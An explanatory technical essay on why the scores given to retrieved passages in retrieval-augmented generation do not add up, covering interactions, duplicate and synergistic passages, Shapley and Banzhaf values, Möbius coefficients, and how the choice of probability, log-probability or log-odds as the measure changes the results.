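# Why the contributions of retrieved passages to a language model's answer do not add up

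## What it means for passages' contributions to add up

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents, and the system puts them in the model's prompt with the question. The model can then answer from material that wasn't in its training data, such as recent news or a company's own files.

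Even with a list of the retrieved passages, a reader cannot tell which of them produced the answer. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for scoring each part of the context by how far it was responsible for the answer. The parts may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words, all called "passages" here. Adding the scores assumes that if one passage contributed 3 and another contributed 2, the two together contributed 5. This is roughly true for many pairs of passages, but for others the combined contribution is much larger or smaller than the sum.

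### Removing passages and scoring the answer

Scores are usually based on ablations, in which the investigator removes some passages from the prompt, runs the model again and records the probability of the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the passages and mention a placeholder as an alternative. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mask the removed parts instead. Deletion shortens the prompt and shifts all the text after the gap, while a mask shows where text was removed, so the two methods may give different numbers.

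Let D be the full set of passages and S the subset that remains after an ablation. The value function v(S) is a single number for how strongly the model supports its original answer when it sees only S. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as the log-probability of that answer:

v(S) = Σₜ log P(token t of the answer | question, S, earlier tokens of the answer)

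The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. This sum is never above zero. A log probability of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82, and −5.0 to about 0.007.

This test uses teacher forcing, which means that at each step the investigator supplies the original answer up to that point and records the probability the model assigns to the next original token. If the model wrote freely after each ablation, every run would produce a different text, leaving no common quantity to compare. But with the answer fixed, the value function measures support for a particular string of words, so a passage that states the same fact in other words may get a lower value than one the answer echoes. The earlier part of the answer also stays in the context, so later tokens can remain probable even after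 the passage that supported them is removed. Kang and colleagues use negative log-perplexity for generated text, which is the same sum divided by the number of tokens. For a fixed answer, this changes only the unit of measurement.

The simplest score that one can build from v is the leave-one-out score, the drop in value when one passage leaves the full context:

LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D without i)

Computing LOO for each of n passages takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with every passage present and one for each removal (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). The joint removal effect of two passages i and j is the drop when both are removed together, v(D) − v(D without i and j). The two contributions add up if this joint effect equals LOO(i) + LOO(j).

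### Causing an answer and supporting it

A drop in v is evidence about what caused the answer, not about whether a passage supports it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for sources that support a statement corroborative attribution, and the search for sources that led the model to produce it contributive attribution. By contributive sources they mainly meant training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the distinction to the prompt. The distinction matters when a model misreads a passage and writes something false. No passage supports the statement, so a corroborative method finds nothing, while a contributive method should identify the misread passage.

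A retrieved document can also support an answer without having helped cause it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the retrieved document names Berlin. A model that had learned the answer in training and then searched for a matching document would give the same citation as a model that took the answer from the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this case to distinguish a correct citation, whose document supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose document also helped cause the model to make it.

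Wallat and colleagues tested how often citations come about in this way. They took short statements that Command R+, Cohere's model for RAG, had already cited, and appended them to other documents. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but had earlier gone uncited. The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from the second figure, which is better evidence of how readily the model cites a document containing a matching phrase than of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

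In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied the problem more directly by replacing a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims kept the original value, which the model must have supplied from its trained weights. So a passage can agree with an answer without having contributed to it. However, a small leave-one-out score does not establish that this happened, because a passage can also have a small score for another reason.

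### Additive values and interactions

A value function is additive if each passage adds a fixed amount whatever else is present:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of aᵢ over the passages i in S

Here v(∅) is the value with no passages and aᵢ is the fixed contribution of passage i. Nematov and colleagues write the condition as v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for sets with no passage in common, which is equivalent once v(∅) is subtracted from every value. If contributions were additive, the leave-one-out score of each passage would equal aᵢ exactly, and with ten passages, eleven runs of the model would be enough to predict its behaviour on all 1,024 possible subsets. Nematov and colleagues state that the log-probability of an answer is not additive in general.

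The departure from additivity for two passages is their interaction. Hold all the other passages fixed, and write v(both), v(first only), v(second only) and v(neither) for the four contexts that differ only in these two. The interaction is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The quantity I is how much more the second passage contributes when the first is present than when it is absent. If I is zero for every pair, whatever other passages are present, then no passage's contribution depends on which others are present, and v is additive.

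The link to removals takes one line of algebra. The two leave-one-out scores are v(both) − v(second only) and v(both) − v(first only), and the joint removal effect is v(both) − v(neither). Subtracting the first two from the third gives

joint removal effect − (LOO(first) + LOO(second)) = −v(both) + v(first only) + v(second only) − v(neither) = −I

The minus sign often causes confusion. When the interaction I is negative, removing both passages lowers v by more than the sum of the two separate drops, and when I is positive, by less. The sign reverses if one starts from v(neither) and adds passages, because the gain from adding both equals the sum of the two separate gains plus I. "Superadditive" therefore describes opposite situations depending on whether one adds or removes passages, so it is safer to name the relation between the passages themselves.

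Redundant passages, which can stand in for one another, make I negative, while synergistic passages, which are useful only or mainly together, make it positive. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, call this the usual reading of the sign in work on explaining models. Their formula reverses the signs of the four terms only because they write it for a loss, which falls when the prediction improves.

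Nematov and colleagues wrote small test cases about invented places and people, so that a model could not answer from memory. In one case, the question is about the weather in Suvsambil, and one passage says it is sunny while another says the sun is shining there. These passages are redundant because the model can answer from either one. If the question is about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, the model needs both a passage that names Savrak as the capital and a passage that gives the weather in Savrak, so these passages are synergistic.

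A third relation is complementarity, as when a question asks for the professions of two people and each passage covers one of them. A full answer needs both passages, yet the interaction I can be close to zero. The log-probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens. If the tokens about the first person depend only on the first passage and those about the second person only on the second, v is a sum of two terms, one for each passage, and I is zero. Real answers will meet this condition only approximately, since a passage about one person may influence how the model phrases the sentence about the other.

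### Two worked examples

The following numbers are invented. In the first case, two passages are near-duplicates, and either one is enough to answer the question. In the second, answering the question takes two steps, and each passage supplies one of them.

| | Duplicates | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| v(both) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| v(either one alone) | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| v(neither) | −5.0 | −5.0 |
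| Cost of each single removal | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Sum of the two single removals | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| Cost of the joint removal | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gain from each passage added alone | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Interaction I | −4.6 | +3.8 |

With duplicates, removing one passage has little effect because the other still contains the fact. Each single removal causes a loss of 0.1, but removing both causes a loss of 4.8, which is 4.6 more than the sum of the single losses. In the two-step case, removing either passage breaks the chain, so each single removal causes a loss of 4.3, and removing the other passage as well adds little. The joint loss is again 4.8, which is 3.8 less than the sum of 8.6.

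Scores that start from an empty context make the opposite errors. Each duplicate alone adds 4.7, so the scores total 9.4 for a pair worth 4.8, while the two steps add only 0.5 each, for a total of 1.0. More generally, according to *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (2026), when two pieces of evidence express the same dependency, the sum of their scores can count it twice, and a plain sum does not level off as substitutes accumulate. One way to compromise between the two starting points is to average over the orders in which passages could be added, as the Shapley value from game theory does.

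The interaction between two passages also depends on what else is in the prompt. If a third copy of the same fact stays in the prompt, removing either or both of the first two barely changes the answer, so their interaction is near zero even though all three passages are redundant. Aghilar and colleagues study the opposite case, an output that depends on whether an odd or even number of three binary inputs are 1. If any input is unknown, the two possible outputs are equally likely, so two inputs have no interaction when the third is missing and a strong one when it is present. They prove that some established pair scores are zero for every pair in this case, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus one quarter. We therefore cannot always tell from a pair's signed score what kind of dependence produced it.

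### Why single scores mislead, and when they do not

Judging by the leave-one-out scores alone, someone might delete both duplicates in the first example as useless, and the answer would lose nearly all its support. In the second example, the scores add up to 8.6 units, but the two passages together contribute only 4.8. The ranking of passages within either prompt might look reasonable, but the totals would not. Comparisons between prompts would be worse, since a passage that fully establishes the answer scores 0.1 in the first example, while one that establishes half of it scores 4.3 in the second.

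Duplicates are common enough in practice for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in long illustrated documents. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the figure of 92% also appears in the text of that page and twice more on page 34. In their main test sample, 19.5% of the questions had such a copy outside the listed evidence.

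They then covered the listed evidence with grey boxes on inputs that did contain a copy. Across four models, 41–56% of the initially correct answers stayed correct after this but became wrong once the boxes covered every known copy. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers from a deliberately selected set and measures correctness instead of log-probability, but the pattern matches the first worked example. Yuan and colleagues caution that removing one region tests whether that region was necessary, and removing all copies tests whether the answer depended on the fact, but neither test shows which copy the model read.

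There is also evidence that contributions do add up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both changed its log-odds by close to the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Liu and colleagues built a faster attribution method on the assumption that contributions add up. Their method scores whole paragraphs first and then examines sentences only in the best ones, which makes sense if the effect of removing a paragraph is about the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, these two quantities had a correlation of 0.97.

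That is a strong result for sentences in the same paragraph. But a correlation does not show that the two quantities are equal, since one could consistently be twice the other. The result also leaves out pairs of sentences from different paragraphs, which are the most likely to interact on this benchmark because the two steps of a HotpotQA question typically rest on different articles. Duplicates in separate paragraphs would be a particular problem for the method, because each paragraph would score low on its own and the first round could discard both.

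Measuring every pair directly would avoid the assumption, but the number of model runs grows quickly with the number of sentences. For the 98 sentences of the Antarctica example, leave-one-out scores take 99 runs, and removing each possible pair would take another 4,753.

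## What the mathematics of coalitions says about single scores

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who can form groups, called coalitions, when a group may earn more or less than its members would earn separately. Context attribution poses the same problem, with passages as the players and v(S) as the payoff of the coalition S. The theory applies to any function that assigns a number to every subset of players, so its results hold regardless of how a language model processes its prompt.

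### Splitting the value function into parts

Measuring every pair of passages would still miss effects that need three or more. A full account gives each set T of passages its own number, the Möbius coefficient m(T), which is the part of v that belongs to T as a set and to none of its smaller subsets. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend. The value of a context is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets it contains:

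v(S) = sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S

One can solve for the coefficients from the smallest sets upwards. The empty set has m(∅) = v(∅), and a single passage has m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅), which is its gain when added alone. For two passages,

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

This is the interaction I of the two passages when the prompt contains no others. Writing |S| for the number of passages in S, the general formula is

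m(S) = sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T) over all subsets T of S

A value function is additive exactly when m(T) is zero for every set of two or more passages.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with words in place of passages. The researchers took a version of BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned to judge film reviews, and computed the coefficients for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one. The coefficients add up to a score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes every coefficient whose set includes that word, and the score drops to −0.96.

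The coefficients also explain why the interaction between two passages depends on what else is in the prompt. If the prompt also holds a set C of other passages, the interaction of passages 1 and 2 is the sum of m(T) over all sets T that consist of those two passages and zero or more members of C. If three passages state the same fact, worth G to the answer, then m({1,2}) = −G and m({1,2,3}) = +G, so the interaction of passages 1 and 2 is −G without the third passage and 0 with it.

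A set of n passages has 2ⁿ coefficients, and computing them all takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. Most may be negligible. Kang and colleagues computed full sets of coefficients for three classifiers with about 20 inputs each, and a few thousand coefficients out of roughly a million were enough to reproduce the outputs almost exactly. In nearly all cases, coefficients for small sets of inputs accounted for most of the output. But none of the three models generated text from retrieved documents, and many coefficients stay large when passages duplicate each other.

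### How each score divides a coefficient

The marginal contribution of passage i to a context S is v(S with i) − v(S). It equals the sum of m(T) over the sets T that contain i and whose other members are all in S. Now suppose that each of the other passages stays in the prompt independently with probability t. The other |T| − 1 members of T are then all present with probability t^(|T|−1), so the expected marginal contribution of passage i is

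cᵢ(t) = sum of t^(|T|−1) · m(T) over all sets T that contain i

The usual single scores all come from this curve. At t = 0 the other passages are absent, so the curve gives the gain from adding passage i alone. At t = 1 they are all present, which gives the leave-one-out score. The Banzhaf value averages passage i's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other passages with equal weight, so it is the curve's value at t = ½.

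A passage's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the passages could arrive. In any order, m(T) is added when the last member of T arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives m(T)/|T| on average. Averaging the curve over all t from 0 to 1 gives the same result, because the average of t^(|T|−1) is 1/|T|. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) use this integral, which they credit to Owen (1972), to compute Shapley values for models that make predictions about molecules.

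With s for the number of passages in T, the four scores treat a coefficient m(T) as follows:

| Score | Value of t | Each member of T receives | All members together receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when added alone | 0 | m(T) if s = 1, otherwise 0 | m(T) if s = 1, otherwise 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | m(T) | s · m(T) |
| Shapley | average over 0 to 1 | m(T)/s | m(T) |
| Banzhaf | ½ | m(T)/2^(s−1) | s · m(T)/2^(s−1) |

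The last column shows why leave-one-out scores have the wrong total. The whole context raises v by v(D) − v(∅), which is the sum of m(T) over all non-empty sets. The leave-one-out scores count each m(T) once for every member, so they add up to the sum of |T| · m(T). Subtracting one from the other gives

sum of leave-one-out scores − (v(D) − v(∅)) = sum of (|T| − 1) · m(T)

A single passage adds nothing to the excess of the summed scores over the total, a pair adds its coefficient once, and a set of three adds its own coefficient twice. When the coefficients of sets of two or more passages are mostly positive, the scores add up to more than the total. When negative coefficients dominate, as with a pair of duplicates, the scores add up to less.

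Shapley values always add up to the total, because the shares of each coefficient add up to that coefficient. Banzhaf values add up to the total when no set larger than a pair has a nonzero coefficient. The Banzhaf shares of a coefficient add up to only three quarters of it for a set of three passages, and half of it for a set of four.

### Duplicates and synergistic passages get the same scores

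Suppose, as an idealised case, that k passages state the same fact, that their order and wording make no difference, and that v rises by G as soon as at least one of them is present. The Möbius coefficients are then +G for every set with an odd number of copies and −G for every nonempty set with an even number, so they sum to G in any context with at least one copy.

If k passages are copies of each other, with k at least two, and any one of them provides the full gain G, then each copy's leave-one-out score is zero, because another copy always remains. The Shapley value averages a passage's contribution over random orders. Only the first copy in an order adds G, and each copy is first with probability 1/k, so its Shapley value is G/k. Its Banzhaf value is G/2^(k−1), because it adds G only when the other k − 1 copies are all absent from a random subset.

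Suppose instead that k passages are useful only together, as when a question takes k steps. The full set has a coefficient of G and every smaller set has zero. Removing any one passage lowers the value by G, so each leave-one-out score is G. The Shapley value is G/k and the Banzhaf value is G/2^(k−1), the same as for duplicates.

| | k exact duplicates | k passages useful only together |
|---|---|---|
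| Gain when added alone | G | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | G |
| Shapley | G/k | G/k |
| Banzhaf | G/2^(k−1) | G/2^(k−1) |
| Actual cost of removing some but not all | 0 | G |

The contribution curves explain this. Each duplicate has the curve G(1 − t)^(k−1), which starts at G and falls to zero as other passages become more likely to be present. Each synergistic passage has the curve G·t^(k−1), which rises from zero to G. The two curves are mirror images around t = ½, so they meet there and have the same average. Likewise, all four passages in the previous section's two invented examples, one with duplicates and one with a two-step question, have a Shapley value of 2.4.

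This ambiguity extends beyond the two pure cases. For any value function v, define a second one by v*(S) = v(D) − v(D without S). Its contribution curves are those of v with t replaced by 1 − t, so it has the same Shapley and Banzhaf values. Someone who sees only those values cannot tell v from v*, even though removing a single passage may have very different effects in the two.

Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Shapley explanations are enough to answer every question about a class of functions only if the class contains no interactions. They also note that the scores don't show whether an interaction is synergistic or redundant. Their setting differs from a prompt because they study a function over a whole distribution of inputs and define redundancy through correlated inputs. But the formula they use, which divides each interaction equally among its members, also applies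 to passages.

Splitting the credit can also change the ranking. If ten passages repeat a fact worth G, each has a Shapley value of 0.1G, so an unrelated passage that independently adds 0.15G ranks above all ten. Their Banzhaf values are even lower, at G/512 each. The ranking is defensible if the scores are meant to show what any one copy adds on average, but it would mislead someone using it to find the fact on which the answer depends most.

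Measuring a passage's effect both when it is added alone and when it alone is removed from the full set distinguishes pure duplicates from purely synergistic passages. A duplicate adds G by itself, but removing it loses nothing. A synergistic passage adds nothing by itself, but removing it loses G. Computing both scores for all n passages takes 2n + 2 model runs, or 22 for ten passages, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values. Shapley values also hide the difference between the two scores because they average a passage's effect over contexts.

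### Three meanings of "additive"

Writers on attribution use the word "additive" for three different properties, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about Shapley values.

To call a value function additive is to make a claim about the model's behaviour, and duplicates and synergistic passages both break it.

Scores can also be additive in the sense that they sum to the total effect of the context, v(D) − v(∅). Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is one of the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Because efficiency constrains only the total over all the passages, it does not determine the effect of removing some of them.

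The axiom that game theorists call additivity is about combining two games. If u and w are value functions for the same passages, each passage's Shapley value under u + w must equal its value under u plus its value under w. For example, with teacher forcing, the log-probability of a two-sentence answer is the log-probability of the first sentence plus that of the second given the first. A passage's Shapley value for the whole answer is therefore the sum of its values for the two sentences, even if the passages interact strongly in both.

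Nematov and colleagues conflate these meanings of additivity. When they list the axioms, they correctly state additivity as a property of combined games, but later they restate it as a requirement that the value function itself be additive. In their introduction, they conclude that the axioms are "generally not satisfied in our RAG setting" because the log-likelihood of an answer is not additive.

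This conclusion does not follow, as one can check from the formula that gives each member m(T)/|T|:

- Efficiency holds because the shares of each coefficient add up to the coefficient.
- Symmetry requires equal scores for two passages that are interchangeable in every context. Such passages have matching coefficients, so they receive equal shares.
- The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a passage that never changes v. Every coefficient that involves such a passage is zero.
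- Additivity holds because the coefficients of u + w are the coefficients of u plus those of w.

None of these steps requires the coefficients of larger sets to be zero, so the axioms hold for every value function, including the log-likelihood of an answer in RAG. Nematov and colleagues are right that the log-likelihood is not additive and that documents interact. They also say that a linear surrogate, a weighted sum fitted to the model's behaviour under many ablations, satisfies additivity by construction. The surrogate is indeed additive, but fitting it does not make the model's behaviour additive.

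If the value function v is not additive, no scores can predict the loss from removing every possible set of passages, however fairly they are assigned. Suppose there were scores aᵢ such that removing any set of passages lowered the value by the sum of their scores. Then the value of every context would be v(D) minus the scores of the missing passages, so v would be additive. For example, if two passages worth G together are either duplicates or useful only together, each has a Shapley value of G/2. But removing one of them loses nothing in the first case and G in the second.

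### The best additive approximation can still be poor

Shapley values are still the best additive approximation to v in a least-squares sense. As Enouen and Liu explain, they are the coefficients found by fitting a weighted sum of passage indicators to the values of all possible contexts. The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large contexts and must be exact for the empty and full ones. Banzhaf values solve a similar problem that weights every context equally and leaves the baseline to be fitted.

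Under equal weighting, the quality of the fit has a simple form for the two pure cases. Let each passage stay in the prompt with probability one half. The value v then has variance G² · 2^(−k) · (1 − 2^(−k)). The fitted function has k terms, each with a slope equal to the Banzhaf value G/2^(k−1), and its variance is k · G²/4^k. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the variance that the best additive model explains:

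share explained = k/(2^k − 1)

For both duplicates and synergistic passages, the share is two thirds for a pair, 43% for three passages and about 1% for ten. An additive model therefore fits even a pair of perfect duplicates fairly well on average, and independent passages in the same prompt would raise the overall fit further. A high average fit is useful evidence that scores predict typical ablations, but the prompt may still contain a pair for which every single-removal prediction is badly wrong.

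### Giving pairs a score of their own

One remedy is to report interactions alongside the single scores. The pairwise Shapley interaction index, which Heidari and Rabusseau credit to Grabisch and Roubens (1999), averages the interaction of passages i and j over contexts made up of the other n − 2 passages:

SII(i, j) = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

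The weights sum to one and give every size of context, from empty to n − 2 passages, the same total weight. In terms of Möbius coefficients, the index is the sum of m(T)/(|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain both passages. It therefore includes the pair's coefficient in full, half the coefficient of each such set of three, and smaller fractions of the coefficients of larger sets.

For any two of k duplicates the index is −G/(k − 1), and for any two of k passages useful only together it is +G/(k − 1). The sign separates the cases that Shapley and Banzhaf values leave tied. With only two passages in the prompt, the index also repairs the prediction for a single removal:

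cost of removing passage i = Shapley value of i + ½ · SII(i, j)

Two duplicates correctly give G/2 − G/2 = 0, and two synergistic passages correctly give G/2 + G/2 = G. Exact computation needs no more runs than exact Shapley values do, since both use the values of all 2ⁿ contexts. But the reader has more to inspect, because ten passages form 45 pairs.

With three or more passages, the index can hide a dependence. Suppose two passages have an interaction of −1 when a third is absent and +1 when it is present. The index averages these to zero, even though the two passages interact in both cases. Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this limit for Faith-SHAP, a related method that scores sets of up to a chosen size. Its scores are enough to answer every question about a class of functions only if those functions contain no interactions among larger sets. Scores for pairs therefore let an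 explanation express more than single scores do, but still not everything, and they make the explanation longer.

### How large the error has to be

An interaction sets a minimum on the error of every additive score. Take the four contexts that contain both, one, the other or neither of two passages, with everything else held fixed. Any additive function has an interaction of zero across these contexts. If the true interaction is I, the four prediction errors must therefore satisfy

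error(both) − error(first only) − error(second only) + error(neither) = I

The absolute errors in the four contexts must add up to at least |I|, so at least one is |I|/4 or more. This holds for any choice of scores, even with a free baseline. For the invented duplicates, whose interaction was −4.6, every additive model is wrong by at least 1.15 units of log-probability in at least one context.

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study the same limitation for larger groups. They add up the absolute error of an additive model over all 2^d subsets of d features, each inserted into an empty input. Their Theorem 2.3 concerns a function with two product terms, defined on three groups of features of equal size. The function increases by one when the first and second groups are both complete, and by one more when the second and third are. In a RAG prompt, the second group could be a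 passage that names a country's capital, while the first and third describe that city's weather and population. An answer about the capital's weather and population needs the name twice, once to use each of the other passages.

With one passage in each group, an additive model has a total error of at least 2 over the eight contexts. One way to reach this minimum is to score the shared passage 1 and the other two 0, even though the full answer needs all three. So minimising the total error does not guarantee sensible attributions.

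For larger d, the theorem expresses the lower bound through linear programming. Any feasible solution of a second, "dual" program gives a valid bound, but some of these bounds are zero, so the theorem alone does not establish how large the error is. You et al. obtained the sizes by solving the programs numerically for up to 20 features. The totals appeared to grow exponentially, and You et al. conjecture that this growth continues.

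That growth in total error overstates how poorly additive scores do, because the number of contexts also grows exponentially. For the function with two product terms, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 2 · 2^(d/3) across 2^d contexts. With 18 features, the total error is 128 across 262,144 contexts, or about 0.0005 per context. The average is this low because the function is zero in almost every context. A model that always predicts zero is therefore almost always right, but it is useless as an explanation.

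A companion theorem in the same paper concerns removing features from a single product, where removing any one of them reduces the value to zero. The error for removing a nonempty set S is the distance between the sum of its scores and 1. Inserting exact duplicates into an empty context gives the same expression, because the first copy contributes the whole value and the rest contribute nothing. The bound therefore applies to copies of a fact within one prompt, provided that the copies are exact and v behaves in this all-or-nothing way.

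For 20 features, the curve fitted by You and colleagues puts the minimum total error at about 185,000, or an average of 0.18 per context for an effect of size 1. Giving every copy a score of 0.1 reaches this minimum. These scores are reasonably accurate when about half the copies are present, but they predict a gain of 0.1 from adding one copy to an empty prompt, where the true gain is 1.

You and colleagues also prove that scores for groups can eliminate the error, with at most one group for each term of the function. The number of terms an explanation needs depends on how it counts a group that is only partly present. With Möbius coefficients, a group counts only when all its members are present, so k synergistic passages need one term, whereas k duplicates need 2^k − 1. If a group instead counts when at least one member is present, the duplicates also need only one term. A short explanation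 of a prompt with both synergistic and duplicate passages would have to use both rules.

### An impossibility result about retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result that seems at first to cover duplicate passages. They consider rankings of input features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated across a dataset, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. The theorem says that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

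- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking places that feature higher.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model in the class, such as all the models obtained by retraining with different random seeds.
- Complete: the ranking decides between every pair of features.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a higher score and some other model gives the second a higher score. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to any model whose scores have the opposite order.

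The assumption is often realistic for models trained on tables of data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed its order of importance in more than 10% of the models. Some correlated pairs kept a stable order. In data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because one was clearly more important than the other.

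The theorem does not apply to duplicate passages in a single prompt given to a fixed model. With only one model, the stability requirement is trivially satisfied, and sorting the passages by score and breaking ties arbitrarily always gives a faithful and complete ranking. Caraker and colleagues exempt training procedures that yield a single model. Collinearity also differs from duplication. It describes how features vary together across many inputs, while in a random ablation the investigator can remove each passage independently, even if two of them have identical text. Duplication then appears as an interaction between the passages in v.

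The result could matter when a provider replaces one version of a model with another, since the two versions might favour different copies of a fact. Caraker and colleagues offer some related evidence for DistilBERT, a small language model. They fine-tuned it with five random seeds and compared how much attention (an internal weighting of words) it gave to neighbouring words. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs. They call this evidence preliminary and do not claim that the theorem extends to attention.

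One recommendation for unstable rankings is to average the scores over many retrained models, so that interchangeable features tie. In the idealised case of a single model, exact duplicates have tied Shapley values, and so do passages that are useful only together. Averaging can therefore stabilise a ranking without showing whether tied passages are duplicates or are useful only together.

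## How the choice of probability, log-probability or log-odds changes the result

The formulas for dividing up v work for any values, but whether v is additive depends on whether it is a probability p, its logarithm, or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). All three come from the same model runs and rank the contexts identically. But the sizes of the differences between contexts depend on the scale, and an interaction compares those differences, so it can also change with the scale.

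### One set of measurements on three scales

Suppose the answer is a single token with log-odds of −4 when the prompt has no passages, and each of two passages adds 3. These invented numbers give the following results:

| | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(both) | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| v(either one alone) | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| v(neither) | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
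| Sum of the two single removals | 6 | 1.22 | 2.37 |
| Cost of the joint removal | 6 | 0.86 | 3.89 |
| Interaction I | 0 | +0.36 | −1.52 |

In log-odds, the two passages' contributions add up exactly. In probability, the losses from removing each passage alone sum to 1.22, more than the 0.86 lost by removing both, so the passages look synergistic. In log-probability, the losses from removing each alone sum to 2.37, less than the 3.89 lost by removing both, so the same passages look redundant.

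The curve that turns log-odds into probability is S-shaped and steepest at p = 0.5. The first passage raises the probability by only 0.25 because it acts on the flat lower part of the curve, while the second crosses the steep middle and raises it by 0.61. Log-probability rises almost one for one with log-odds while p is small and flattens as p approaches 1, so the first passage adds 2.70 and the second only 1.19. Because the slope of log-probability against log-odds always falls as log-odds rise, any two passages that each add a fixed positive amount of log-odds will look at least slightly redundant in log-probability.

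### The ceiling

If the baseline log-odds are −1 and each passage adds 5, the probability is 0.269 with neither passage, 0.982 with one and 0.9999 with both. One passage makes the answer nearly certain, so the second can barely raise its probability. Removing either passage alone lowers the probability by about 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.73. On this scale the passages look like duplicates, although neither repeats the other and their contributions to the log-odds add up exactly. Log-probability also has a ceiling, so the losses from the single removals sum to only 0.036, while the joint loss is 1.31.

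Counting correct answers makes the problem worse. If an answer counts as correct when p is above 0.5, the first example needs both passages and the second needs only one. The first pair therefore appears perfectly synergistic and the second perfectly redundant, even though both add up exactly in log-odds. The percentages Yuan and colleagues reported for covered copies of a fact have this limitation, so the repeated text itself is better evidence of redundancy in that case.

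The same difficulty arises in activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, can raise that probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In a GPT-2 XL experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the ratio used to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference, the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one.

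Whether the ceiling on probability distorts the result depends on the question. Probability is the relevant measure of whether the model will still give its answer after a deletion, and in the second example it will if either passage is deleted alone. But the ceiling would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model treats the passages as separate evidence.

### The case for log-odds

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their linear surrogate to log-odds because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum can take any value. Log-odds can also take any value, so every prediction the surrogate makes corresponds to a valid probability.

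*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama-2 models respond when told not to say a certain word, gives two further arguments for using log-odds. The first is that log-odds rise by the same amount as a token's logit if the other logits stay fixed. The token's odds equal the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, so adding c to its logit multiplies the odds by eᶜ and raises the log-odds by exactly c. The second is that log-probability barely changes near certainty. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, but the log-probability rises by only 0.01.

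The second argument comes from Bayes' rule. If a piece of evidence has probability a when a statement is true and b when it is false, then learning it adds log(a/b) to the statement's log-odds. Several pieces of evidence add their separate amounts if they are independent both when the statement is true and when it is false. In the first example each passage adds 3, which is what a Bayesian would add after reading something about 20 times as likely if the answer were right as if it were wrong. We would therefore expect contributions to add in log-odds for an ideal reader with two independent sources, but not for duplicates, because the second copy gives the reader no new information.

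Neither argument guarantees that passages' effects on a model's log-odds will add up. A passage usually changes the logits of competing answers too, and two passages may both suppress the same competitor. *Forbidden Facts* itself found that the separate effects of Llama-2's internal components, measured in log-odds, summed to less than their joint effect. Log-odds also exaggerate differences that may not matter. If one copy of a fact gives the answer a probability of 99% and a second copy raises it to 99.99%, removing the second lowers the log-odds by 4.6, though hardly any reader would notice the change.

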